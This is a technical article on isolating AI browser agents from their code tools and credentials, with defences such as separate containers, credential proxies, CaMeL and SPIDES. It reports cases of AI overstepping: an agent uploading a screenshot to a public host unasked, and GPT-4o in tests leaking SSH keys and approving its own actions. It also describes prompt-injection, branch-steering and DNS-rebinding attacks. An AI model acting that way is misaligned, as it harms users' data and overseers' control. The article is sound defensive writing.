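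Running the browser and the code in one container protects the rest of the computer from both browser exploits and harmful commands, but it doesn't protect the browser and the code from each other. A page that escapes from Chromium can read the workspace and run programs there, and a harmful script may be able to read the browser's cookies from the disk. If the bookkeeper used this arrangement, her login to the supplier's portal and her Python script would share a container.

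The main attraction of running the browser and code together is convenience. AIO Sandbox combines a browser, a shell and a code editor in one Docker container. Its documentation advertises that the shell can immediately open any file the browser downloads, which the invoice task requires. In April 2026, the examples for Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the container system Kubernetes, still included such an all-in-one environment.

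OpenHands has since changed a lot, but it hasn't separated the browser from the code. The new toolkit, described in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), makes the container optional, and a developer who doesn't use one runs the agent and its tools directly on the computer. The toolkit's official images put Chromium in the same container as the agent program. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the Jupyter tool was gone by July 2026, but the default tools still included a terminal and a browser.

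In the setup described by the current guide, OpenHands' *Docker Sandbox*, the browser tools are also inside the container that runs the agent's commands. OpenHands' *Overview* recommends Docker for the finished application and describes the alternative without a container as "unsafe, but fast".

### Separate containers for the browser and the code

In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, an Orchestrator agent plans the task and assigns each step to a specialist agent (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025).

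```
Orchestrator
  |-- WebSurfer  --> Container with the browser
  |-- Coder      --> Container for Python and Bash
  |-- FileSurfer --> Container with file tools
```

For the invoice task, the Orchestrator would tell WebSurfer to collect the invoices. FileSurfer could convert the PDFs to text, and Coder would write a script to add up the amounts and run it in its own container. If the script failed, Coder could correct it up to three times. The agents share a workspace on the user's machine, so the containers aren't completely cut off from each other.

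If a page's code escapes from this browser, it runs in a container with no shell tool for the agent and no Python environment. It can still run its own programs there and read whatever the browser has open. To reach the script, it has to break out of the container or go through something the browser and the script share.

Magentic-UI's browser also starts without the user's cookies or saved logins. WebSurfer has an allowlist and asks the user before visiting any website that isn't on the list. A component called ActionGuard requests approval for actions that might be irreversible, such as uploading a file.

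Mozannar and colleagues tested these defences on 24 adversarial scenarios, which included fake browser updates, requests to read private keys and pages with injected instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against the default configuration. The researchers then disabled the protections in a development version that used GPT-4o. The model still detected the social engineering, but injected instructions led it to send out private SSH keys, create a permanent access key on GitHub and search email for one-time codes. It also logged in to Magentic-UI's own web interface and approved its own actions.

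The large contrast doesn't show how much the separate containers contributed, because the researchers switched off several protections at once, and some of them, such as the approval requests, have nothing to do with containers. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones would probably resist more of the injections, though that would be even weaker evidence about the containers.

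One of Perot and Chen's demonstration agents has a similar layout, with a Firefox-based browser in one gVisor container and the agent's code in another. Perot and Chen weren't sure they could trust the browser project, so they also built its software inside a temporary sandbox. Separation can thus help even if the browser software was malicious from the start.

### A container for each MCP server

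GitHub's system for automated agent workflows applies the same idea to tools in general. The agent runs in one container, and each MCP server, a program that offers tools to the model, runs in another. A gateway starts the servers and passes requests to them. If one of the servers is Playwright MCP, the arrangement looks like this:

```
Agent container (with shell)
  --> Squid proxy
    --> MCP gateway
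          |-- Container: Playwright MCP and its browser
          |-- Container: another MCP server
```

In this setup, the agent's request to click goes through the Squid proxy to the gateway, which forwards it to the Playwright container. The gateway can also refuse the request, because operators can list the tools that each server may offer, and GitHub blocks the rest.

If the operator left Playwright MCP's scripting function, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, turned on, the code it ran would be in the Playwright container and couldn't directly read the agent's files. It is still better to leave the function off the tool list.

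According to GitHub, a compromised server can't access the memory or state of other components. An attacker would need a flaw in the gateway, the firewall or the layers below them, such as the container software or the kernel. The gateway is a particularly valuable target because it controls Docker on the machine, which it needs to start the other containers. GitHub also offers a more permissive mode for agents that don't work in a normal container. This mode gives the agent write access to the user's home folder on the host, which removes much of the protection for files.

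GitHub also splits the agent's work into stages. While the agent runs, it has only read access to the project on GitHub. If it proposes a comment or a code change, the system saves the proposal as a file. After the agent has finished, a separate job checks the file for leaked secrets and malicious changes. If the proposal passes, another job with write access carries it out. This limits what a misled model can do, which separate containers can't do on their own. However, the check relies partly on another language model, and it covers only changes to GitHub projects, so a form that the agent submitted on the supplier's portal would take effect immediately.

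### A remote browser

The browser can also run on a hosting provider's computers. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a hosted service with separate environments for browsing and for code, which an agent can control through MCP or a programming library. Amazon's AgentCore offers a similar pair of environments, and Browserbase rents out only browsers.

```
Operator's side                    Provider's side
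Agent program  --- internet --->   Browser --> websites
  |-- Code environment
```

The agent program sends each click over the internet and receives a snapshot or screenshot in return. AgentBay can also stream the screen live so a person can watch or take over.

If code on a page escapes the hosted browser, it reaches the provider's machine, not the bookkeeper's office computer, and the provider is responsible for keeping it away from other customers. The browser also can't open the accounting database on her office network, because the browser isn't on that network. An operator can lose this advantage by connecting the hosted browser to a private network, as in the AWS design with its own firewall.

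The provider has to be trustworthy, since its machines handle the logged-in session and every page the agent opens. Downloads also land on the provider's computer, so the bookkeeper needs some way to move the invoices to her script.

### Which harms does each arrangement stop?

The table assumes that the boundaries hold and that the operator has added no allowlist.

| Harm | Browser and code in one container | Separate containers, including MCP servers | Remote browser |
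| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens an unintended site | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Data goes to an outsider | Only files outside the container are safe | A taken-over browser can't read the code's files, but the agent can still send them | As with separate containers |
| Someone misuses a logged-in session | No protection | Scripts can't read the cookies, but the agent can still misuse the session | As with separate containers |
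| A page exploits the browser | Protects the host, but not the code | Protects the host and the code | Protects the operator's computers |
| Page text leads to harmful commands | Protects the host, but not the browser or workspace | Protects the host and browser, but not the workspace | As with separate containers |
| The agent reaches internal addresses | No protection without network rules | No protection without network rules | The browser can't reach the operator's network, but the code may |

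Separation works best against a browser exploit. In the other rows the protection is partial or absent, mostly because the model has legitimate access to both environments. It reads a page in one and writes a command that runs in the other. Suppose an invoice contains a note to delete the older invoices "to avoid duplicates". If the model follows the note and writes the command, the code container will run it, even though the boundary between the environments is intact.

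Perot and Chen came across a harmless example when they asked their first agent for a screenshot of a website. The chat interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent, without being told to, uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture showed only gVisor's home page. If it had shown the supplier's prices, the sandbox would not have prevented the upload, but a network allowlist would have.

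### Should the agent program be in the sandbox too?

Operators also have to decide where to run the agent program, which calls the model and passes its choices to the tools. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes two patterns that Browser Use has tried in its cloud service.

In the first pattern, the company isolates only the code tool. The agent program runs on the company's own server and sends each script to a sandbox, which returns the output. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar setup, a hosted shell tool, for agents that need a shell only occasionally. In the second pattern, the company isolates the whole agent. The agent program and its code tool run together in a sandbox, and a service outside the sandbox, called the control plane, holds the credentials and contacts the model for the agent.

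Browser Use first isolated the tool, and Cundric thought the security of that design was fine. But the agent programs shared a server with the company's public API. Every running agent stopped whenever the company installed an update, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the API for everyone.

Each agent now has its own small virtual machine, which starts in under a second and suspends when idle. The control plane enforces spending limits and stores the conversation, so a new machine can continue if the old one crashes. But every operation takes an extra trip over the network, and the company runs three services instead of one. Cundric says the delay is negligible compared with the time the model takes to respond.

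The move probably improved security as well. If hostile text exploits a bug in the agent program, the attacker ends up in a sandbox with little to steal. But the model's scripts now run next to the program that controls the agent, so a harmful script might interfere with it. Browser Use makes this harder by removing the program's readable source code and root privileges before the agent starts. Neither pattern specifies where the browser should run. If it runs in the same sandbox, the browser and the code share one environment again.

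Anthropic went in the opposite direction with Cowork. The first version ran both the agent program and the code inside a virtual machine, with access only to the user's chosen folder and a settings folder. Anthropic's engineers liked that no program outside the machine could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. An injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without protection.

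But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent program out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. The engineers say this had minimal effect on security, because the machine still restricts the files and network the code can reach.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine changed, and some needed databases or other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. For a browser agent, where the server runs could matter more than where the agent program runs. If the bookkeeper added Playwright MCP to Cowork as a local server, the server would run on her office computer, and so would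 its browser unless she configured it otherwise. The supplier's web pages would then load outside the virtual machine that runs her Python script.

Browser Use and Anthropic both changed their designs mainly for reliability, but they chose opposite designs because they had different problems. Browser Use had to keep thousands of agents from disrupting a shared server, while Anthropic needed a desktop program that could still respond when its sandbox failed. Both designs keep the model's code in a sandbox, which matters most for security.

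Separation can make an agent less reliable. The old version of OpenHands ran the agent program and the tools in separate environments, which could fall out of sync if one crashed. The new version runs them together. Wang and colleagues ran both versions side by side for 15 days in 2025 and found that the software itself caused 78 errors per 1,000 conversations in the old version and 30 in the new one. More than half of the old version's errors were failed logins between the two environments, which better engineering might have fixed without combining them. The comparison also measured only reliability, so it doesn't support running a browser in the same environment as a shell.

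### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

All of these designs work only if the boundary holds. The main types of boundary differ in what an attacker inside must break to reach the host.

| Boundary | What stands between the program and the host | What an attacker has to break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary container | Limits that the host's own kernel enforces | The host kernel or the container software |
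| gVisor | A second kernel, written as an ordinary program, that handles the container's system calls | gVisor, and then the limits on gVisor's own process |
| Small virtual machine | A complete kernel of its own, on simulated hardware | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or its simulated devices |

Programs in an ordinary container make system calls directly to the host's kernel. The container's filter blocks some of these calls, but a bug in a permitted one may be enough to let a program escape. This is another reason to keep Chromium's sandbox on, since it allows a renderer far fewer system calls than a container allows its programs.

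With gVisor, most of those calls never reach the host's kernel. An attacker can take over a virtual machine's kernel and still be confined to that machine. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms around Cowork's code. It enforces two of them from outside the virtual machine, so they would still work if an attacker gained root inside it.

Stronger boundaries used to be much slower to start, but Browser Use's machines show that they don't have to be. Anthropic chooses a boundary for each product based on what it has to protect and how much the user understands. It runs code for claude.ai in gVisor containers on its own servers. Claude Code uses a lighter sandbox provided by the operating system because its users are mostly developers who can judge a command. Cowork uses a full virtual machine because office workers can't be expected to judge commands themselves.

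Virtual machines also hide their contents from the owner. Companies complained to Anthropic that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's machine. Administrators can export its event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

All three types can be broken. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock* that agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines through careless settings and software bugs. Careless settings matter at least as much as the type of boundary. For instance, an agent in a container that can control Docker on its host can escape without a kernel bug. In Anthropic's experience, the established sandboxes held, but an allowlist proxy that the company had written itself failed.

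Abdollahi and colleagues want the rules to hold even if an agent takes over its entire virtual machine. They put the software that checks file and network requests in a second virtual machine, and use special processor features to protect the two machines from each other and from the host. Their prototype, which runs on a development board, cuts network throughput by half or more, though they expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The design wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow.

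A strong boundary is also of little use if people find it too awkward to use. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox that runs coding agents on Macs in small virtual machines, adds features to remove obstacles found in a user study. Users can drag files into the sandbox and copy and paste in both directions. It also opens network ports automatically and shares the user's login with the virtual machine. These features may persuade more people to use a sandbox, but each is also a way across the boundary.

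## What still passes between the browser and the code once they are separated?

The bookkeeper's task still requires connections between the browser and the code. The invoices have to get from the portal to her Python script, the model has to see enough of the pages to find them, and the agent program needs a connection to the browser to control it. An attacker can use any of these connections without breaking out of a container.

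### Text that passes through the model

The model connects the two environments, because it reads the pages and writes the script. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source assistants that can run shell commands and install extensions. All four put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, the text a model processes together. The researchers compare the context to a computer's memory, which an operating system normally divides so that programs can't interfere with each other.

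For a task as predictable as the bookkeeper's, it would help a lot if the model wrote the script before the browser opened the portal. The model can work from only her request and perhaps an old invoice that she has checked, so text on the portal can't influence the first version of the script. She also has to limit what the script returns to the model, because an error message can include text from the invoice that caused it, and that text can influence the code if the model rewrites the script after reading it.

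### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more general solution with two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. Only the quarantined model reads untrusted text, and it has no tools. The controller stores that text under variable names, and the privileged model works only with the names.

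Suppose the agent needs the total from invoice 4471:

1. The privileged model asks for the invoice. The controller downloads it, stores its text as `$VAR1` and returns only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the total in `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the text and sends the question to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to pass `$VAR2` to the script.

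If the invoice contains an instruction to delete files, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting them. Willison lets the privileged model see an answer, rather than a variable standing for it, only if software can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "paid" or "unpaid".

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

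The pattern also has a gap when the software works correctly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses it formally and finds that an injection can't add a tool call to the plan but can change the contents of a call already in it. In the paper's example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where data came from. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his own pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works. The privileged model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. If the bookkeeper also wanted the supplier to confirm the total, a simplified plan might be:

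```python
invoices = download_invoices("2026-Q3")
totals = [ask_quarantined("Total amount?", i) for i in invoices]
address = ask_quarantined("Supplier's email?", invoices[0])
send_email(address, sum(totals))
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and attaches tags to each value. Before every tool call, it checks the tags against a set of policies. Here the tags would show that the email address came from an invoice, so a policy could block sending anything to it. The bookkeeper would do better to take the address from her own records.

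Tags on values can still miss information that the plan reveals through the steps it takes. If the agent uses a private figure to choose which of two harmless messages to send, the recipient learns something about the figure even though neither message contains it. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but the formal analysis doesn't cover that mode.

### What these defences cost

CaMeL's planner, like COBRA's, works without access to the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, including branches for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A quarantined vision model then answers questions about the screen, and its answers determine which branch the software follows. The plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared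 with 52 lines and 4 branches on an older benchmark with simple tools such as "send email".

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe UCM, a system that lets the planner see most of the page. Placeholders replace only the text that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. The planner can query a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer has to be true or false, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

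*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also hides confidential text, using a modified version of Playwright MCP. The model can ask to see a hidden value, but the software then treats its later actions differently. For example, if the model has read a stranger's message, the software asks the user before every click on a site the user trusts, because the message might have prompted the click.

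| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL for computer use | 31 of 109 at the first attempt, 62 within five | Both attacks that manipulated the choice of branch | 1.88 times the tokens |
| UCM | About as many as an undefended agent, on 100 tasks | None in its own test, 4.6% to 6.8% in the SPIDES test | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price |
| SPIDES | 67.1% to 86.1% of 56 tasks, depending on the model | None | 1.84 user approvals per completed task |

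The tasks differ too much to compare completion rates directly. Foerster and colleagues report retaining up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. In real use, someone would have to recognize the successful attempt, and the failed ones might already have changed something. The first-attempt result is probably a better guide.

Both successful attacks in the researchers' test were forms of branch steering, which COBRA's planned limits also address. For instance, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get a click that the plan reserved for real notices. The researchers checked the vision model's answers against the page's code and against a second model, but neither check was reliable. A browser allowlist would still limit where such a click could lead.

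The SPIDES result is better. The test covered five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of them completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, partly because hiding passwords and similar text prevented some refusals by the providers' safety filters. Zverev and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the output of any model that reads untrusted text, so the zero holds even if the model fails to resist an injection. But it requires a user who always recognizes a harmful request for approval, which is unrealistic given how readily people approve requests.

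SPIDES also needs website operators to label their pages. If the supplier's portal has no labels, neither of the bookkeeper's options suits her. If she trusts the portal, SPIDES treats everything on it as trusted and public, including messages from strangers. If she leaves it off her trusted list, SPIDES treats its text as untrusted but still treats the supplier's prices as public.

UCM can work without the operator's help. A language model examines the page's structure, with all the text removed, and identifies the parts that outsiders probably wrote. Compared with labels made by hand, it missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Each missed group could let an injection through, so this method protects less well than correct labels.

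Restricting answers to numbers and dates prevents an invoice from passing on a command, but a hostile invoice could still lead the quarantined model to report a false total. This is a much smaller problem for the bookkeeper than a harmful command, since she can compare the total with her records. The restriction also rules out questions that need a written answer. On a copy of GitLab, an agent with UCM couldn't report which new feature an issue requested unless the user approved the text.

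That limitation matters most for programming. If a user asks an agent to install software by following a guide on the web, the agent needs the guide's commands, which can't be reduced to a number or a date. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity used a guide of this kind. It is safer to run such commands in a temporary environment with a short network allowlist and no secrets.

Some tasks also need more context than a strict system provides. Iqbal notes that INTACT, which shows its model one page element at a time, can't compare values in different elements. It couldn't tell which of two invoices was later if their dates were in separate elements.

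Splitting browsing and coding between two agents doesn't by itself keep injected instructions from reaching the coding agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows how an injection hidden in a database can cross from one agent to another. A browsing agent could likewise pass on an instruction in a free-text summary, so messages between the agents need the same limits as any other untrusted text. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents affects how much usefulness they lose under such limits. Better arrangements recovered some of the loss, but the researchers conclude that design alone can achieve only so much. They propose to work next on rules for safely releasing restricted data.

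### Downloads and shared folders

The invoices have to move as files. The easiest method is a folder that both containers can open, but this lets files move in either direction. A page that takes over the browser could alter the script, and a harmful script could leave a confidential file where the browser can upload it.

Playwright MCP partly limits this by letting the browser upload files only from the workspace roots, the folders that the MCP client has declared as its workspace. If the client declares none, the browser can upload only from the folder where the server started, according to the release notes for version 0.0.55, which NewReleases reproduces. The option `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` removes both this limit and the block on file:// addresses, as Playwright confirms in its current list of options.

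Neither limit restricts which files within the workspace the agent can access. If the bookkeeper starts the server in her home folder and the client declares no roots, the agent could upload any document there. Since the maintainers don't consider these limits a security boundary, the containers should enforce their own boundary.

A safer arrangement uses a separate folder for each direction. The browser saves the invoices in one folder, which the code container can read but not change. The script writes its results to another, which the browser container can't open:

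```
docker run --rm --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/invoices,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/results,dst=/out \
  invoice-code python /app/total.py
```

The script is in a third folder, `/app`, inside the code container, because many programs automatically load code or settings from the folder they run in, and a download shouldn't be able to supply either. The container has no network access, since adding up invoices doesn't require it. If a malformed PDF exploited the software that reads it, the attacker could access the invoices and results but would have no direct way to send them out.

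With a remote browser, a small transfer program can fetch the files from the provider. It should accept only what the task needs, for example PDFs below a certain size, and give them new names. This check keeps out scripts and other unexpected files, but it doesn't make a PDF's text trustworthy.

Playwright's settings also belong outside any shared folder. Its configuration file can name scripts to run when the browser starts, so a program that can change the file could add code to the browser's side. The operator can prevent this by making the file read-only and keeping it out of the code container.

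### Ports that control the browser

Software that controls a browser needs a way to send it commands, and a port that accepts commands from the agent may accept them from other programs too.

One such port belongs to the DevTools protocol. Playwright MCP can use it to connect to a running browser with the option `--cdp-endpoint`. A script that could reach the same port could read the open pages and act in the bookkeeper's logged-in session without breaking out of its container. Chromium's ordinary debugging port doesn't require a password, so the operator should start the browser and Playwright in the same container and keep the port closed to every other container. When Playwright connects to a hosted browser, it can send an access token in extra headers for the provider to check.

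Normally the MCP client starts the Playwright server and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. If the operator adds `--port 8931`, the server accepts requests over HTTP on that port instead, and a program that can use the port can call the browser tools. The server listens only on localhost by default, but the documentation suggests `--host 0.0.0.0` for containers, which opens the port on every network the container belongs to.

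Before version 0.0.40, even a web page could send requests to the Playwright server. NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes this to a DNS rebinding flaw. Once an attacker pointed their domain name to the user's machine, the browser would still treat the server as part of the attacker's website and allow the page's requests. According to the title of GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), attackers could use all of the server's tools this way. The security company VulnCheck rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or high severity.

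The fix relies on the Host header, which contains the host name the browser is trying to reach. During a rebinding attack, this header still contains the attacker's domain. According to Miggo's *CVE 2025 9611*, an entry in a security company's database, the repaired server checks the header against a list and returns a 403 error if the name isn't on it. NVD instead describes the flaw as a missing check of the Origin header, which identifies the website that sent a request.

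The `--allowed-hosts` option sets this list. By default, the server accepts only the host it listens on, according to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify. If the agent program connects from another container using a name such as `browser`, the operator has to add that name. The value `*` would also allow the connection, but it turns off the check and brings back the risk of DNS rebinding.

The `--allowed-hosts` list protects the server from hostile web pages because a page can't choose its Host header. It doesn't stop the agent's Python scripts, which can write any name in that header. Only a network rule or a separate login check can protect the server from those scripts.

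Separate containers can also share a network by accident. Each container normally has its own localhost, but all the containers in a Kubernetes pod, a group that runs together, share one. Docker containers can also share one if the operator configures them to. The code container could then reach a Playwright server that listens only on localhost. Putting the browser and the code in separate pods prevents this, provided that network rules also block traffic between the pods.

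For the bookkeeper, the connections could look like this:

```
Agent program
  |-- Playwright and browser --> egress proxy --> portal
  |-- Code container (no network)
```

Only the agent program can reach both the browser and the code. If scripts run in the same container as the agent program, they can usually open the same network connections, which weakens the separation. A proxy connects GitHub's agents to their language model, and GitHub similarly warns operators not to rely on it to separate the agent program's requests from those of other code in the same container.

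### Browser tools that run code

Playwright MCP has two tools for running JavaScript, and Playwright's *Code Execution* explains where each one runs.

| | `browser_evaluate` | `browser_run_code_unsafe` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the code runs | Inside the web page | In the Playwright server's process |
| Typical use | Read a page's title or an element's properties | Carry out several browser steps at once |
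| What limits it | The browser's rules for web pages | Whatever confines the server |

Code inside a page has roughly the same powers as the website's own scripts. It can read the supplier's page and send requests in the bookkeeper's session, but the browser's sandbox and the same-origin policy still restrict it. Its requests come from the browser, so a request-level allowlist can check them.

Code in the server process runs outside the browser and can control every page through Playwright. Because the maintainers consider the tool equivalent to remote code execution, an operator has to assume that the code can also read files, start programs and open network connections. This undoes the separation, because the agent can now run a harmful command through the browser tool without using the restricted code container.

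Where the server runs determines how much damage this can do. If the server shares a container with the browser, the code can take the browser's cookies but still has to get past that container's network rules. If the server runs on the bookkeeper's office computer and only the browser is remote, the code runs on her computer too, and the remote browser does not protect her from it.

The tool can also load its code from a file in the workspace. If downloads go there, a file from a website could run as code in the server process, which is another reason to keep the folders apart.

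Turning the tool off makes some tasks less convenient. Playwright's documentation recommends it for complex sequences, embedded frames and unusual waiting conditions, among other uses. None of the bookkeeper's steps seems to need it. In GitHub's format, her list of allowed tools could be:

```
allowed: [browser_navigate, browser_snapshot, browser_click,
          browser_type, browser_wait_for]
```

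This list omits `browser_evaluate` as well. SPIDES always blocks both tools, because software can't determine what arbitrary code will do before it runs. An operator who needs to read a property that the snapshot leaves out might reasonably allow `browser_evaluate` alone, but the code it runs can also submit forms and change the page.

### Holding back the results

When the code finishes, its results may need to go elsewhere, such as a database or a public project. In GitHub's staged workflow, a component called SafeOutputs holds the agent's proposed changes until separate jobs have checked them.

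GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, describes three checks that use fixed rules. The first allows only the types of change the operator has chosen, such as comments or new issues, and limits their number, for example to three proposed code changes per run. The second removes unwanted content such as web addresses, and the third removes secrets.

A second language model then checks the proposals, including for actions outside the task. It receives the proposed changes and the original instructions but has no write access, and nothing goes ahead without its approval. Operators can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for passwords and keys. Scanners are a sensible addition because text that misled the first model could also mislead the second, while a scanner doesn't follow instructions in the text it examines.

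Fixed rules can also miss sensitive data and harmful changes. They detect a typical access key more easily than a supplier's price list, and a harmful change may look like an ordinary one. The limits on the type and number of actions still apply in those cases, so an agent allowed to post one comment can't delete the project.

The bookkeeper could do the same on a smaller scale. Her script would write a table of invoice numbers, dates and amounts to the results folder. A short program outside the code container would accept the table only if every column had the expected format, every invoice number matched a downloaded file and the total was correct. After she approved the table, that program would enter the amounts in the accounting system, so neither the browser nor the script would need access to that system.

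## Where should passwords, keys and logged-in sessions be kept?

In the bookkeeper's setup, the browser needs a login for the portal, the agent program needs an API key for its language model, and the program that enters the amounts needs credentials for the accounting system. None of these secrets should be kept where the model's scripts run, because a script could steal them.

People often set up ordinary automation without regard to this. GitHub explains that in a standard GitHub Actions job, access tokens are in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. A prompt-injected agent with a shell could search them, along with SSH keys and old logs, and publish what it finds in a comment. Keys in project folders are also easy to overlook. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a mode in which the agent can't change the user's original files but can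 still read them all, including the `.env` files where programmers often keep keys.

Keeping a secret out of the sandbox prevents copying but not misuse. By default, Docker's sandboxes can use the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs data with them on request. The keys stay on the user's computer, but any process in the sandbox can ask for a signature. A harmful script could therefore log in to a server that accepts those keys, if the network policy allows the connection. The script would lose that ability when the sandbox stopped, whereas someone with a copy of the key could still use it months later. Operators who don't need SSH can turn off SSH agent forwarding.

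### Credential proxies for the code environment

A credential proxy lets a script use an API key without having it:

1. The script sends a request with a placeholder where the key should be.
2. A proxy outside the sandbox checks whether this destination may receive the key.
3. The proxy puts the real key into the request's header.
4. It sends the request to the service and passes the reply back to the script.

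The proxy can only change a request that it can read. For calls to its own models, Anthropic lets the operator set the proxy's address as the API address, so requests reach the proxy unencrypted and the proxy encrypts them before sending them on. For other HTTPS services, the proxy has to intercept TLS.

The operator can avoid interception by offering the model a custom tool, such as `download_invoices`. A program outside the sandbox then makes the authenticated request. This also limits the agent to requests that the tool supports.

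Browser Use keeps real credentials outside its agents' virtual machines for everything the agents do. According to Cundric, each virtual machine receives only a session token, a session ID and the address of the control plane, the outside service that holds the credentials. Every request carries the token, and the control plane checks that the session is still active before carrying out the operation. When an agent calls the language model, the virtual machine sends only the new messages, and the control plane adds the stored conversation.

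To transfer files, the virtual machine requests presigned URLs from the control plane. These are temporary addresses that each permit a particular upload or download. The virtual machine then transfers the files directly to or from Amazon's storage without ever receiving an AWS key.

The session token is itself a secret, so the agent program reads it into memory and deletes it from the environment variables before any of the model's code runs. Cundric says the token is useless outside the sandbox's private network. A script that obtained it inside the sandbox could presumably still make requests as that session and run up costs until it reached the spending limit.

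GitHub keeps the secrets in two trusted containers, separate from the agent's. An API proxy holds the token for the language model, and the MCP gateway holds the credentials for the MCP servers. But GitHub warns that the API proxy doesn't authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so a harmful script there could send its own requests to the model at the operator's expense, although it couldn't take the token. The proxy logs authenticated requests, which would at least help someone investigate afterwards.

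Docker's version runs on the user's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the sandbox normally receives only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, while the real key stays in the operating system's password store. On a Linux server without such a store, Docker saves the key in an ordinary file that only file permissions protect.

The proxy adds keys only to HTTPS requests to particular domains. Docker's kits need the user's approval for each credential and its domains, except those that come with the product. The proxy overwrites the authentication header, so it should also replace an attacker's key of the kind used against Cowork, if the key is in that header.

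A key can also come back in a reply, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for keys that users define themselves and masks them, including in some common encodings. Docker cautions that this can't catch everything. The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, and it could miss a key that the service had split across several fields. A kit can also turn off masking for OAuth tokens, the temporary credentials that a login service issues, and the real token then enters the sandbox.

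| System | What the agent's environment holds | Where the real keys are | What a harmful script could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser Use | A session token | The control plane | Act as that session, if it obtained the token |
| GitHub | No model or MCP credentials | The API proxy and MCP gateway | Call the model and the permitted tools |
| Docker | A placeholder | The user's computer | Use each key on its approved domains |

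These proxies hide a key without reducing its rights. Docker's example for GitHub uses the token from the user's own command-line login, so the agent can do whatever that token permits on the approved domains. A separate key with fewer rights is safer. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lets customers give a sandbox access through a service key, then reduce that access by restricting the key's role or end it by deleting the key.

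### Whose browser session?

Credential proxies work poorly with ordinary websites, which are designed for a person to type a password into a form. After login, the website usually sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser returns with every later request. Until the session ends, anyone with a copy of that cookie can often act as the user without knowing the password. The browser needs the cookie, so the operator can only choose which sessions to put in the browser and how much each one allows.

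The riskiest choice is to run the agent in the user's everyday browser. Playwright offers an extension that connects the agent to the user's existing tabs and reuses their logins, cookies and installed extensions. This saves the bookkeeper from logging in again, but it also gives the agent access to her email, her bank and everything else she has open. Email access is especially dangerous because other sites send password resets and one-time codes by email, which the attack on Comet exploited.

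Playwright MCP's default profile is separate from that browser, and according to Playwright's *Profile & State*, each workspace gets its own. The profile starts empty, but logins persist between sessions and accumulate. If the bookkeeper used the same workspace for the supplier's portal in March and the company's bank in April, both sessions could still be active when an injection occurs in May.

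Playwright MCP's `--isolated` option starts each session with a fresh profile and writes nothing to disk. Playwright's separate command-line tool also keeps its profile in memory by default, and Playwright's *Sessions & Dashboard* shows how to run several named sessions, each with its own cookies. An operator can therefore give every task its own session. The `--shared-browser-context` option in Playwright MCP prevents this separation by making all connected clients share one session.

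A fresh profile still needs a login. The bookkeeper can log in once, save the cookies to a file and load them at the start of each task:

```
npx @playwright/mcp@latest --isolated --storage-state=./auth-state.json
```

Playwright's maintainers warn that someone could use such a file to impersonate the user, so it needs the same protection as a password. The operator should also keep the optional storage tools turned off, because they would let the model list cookies and save them to a file.

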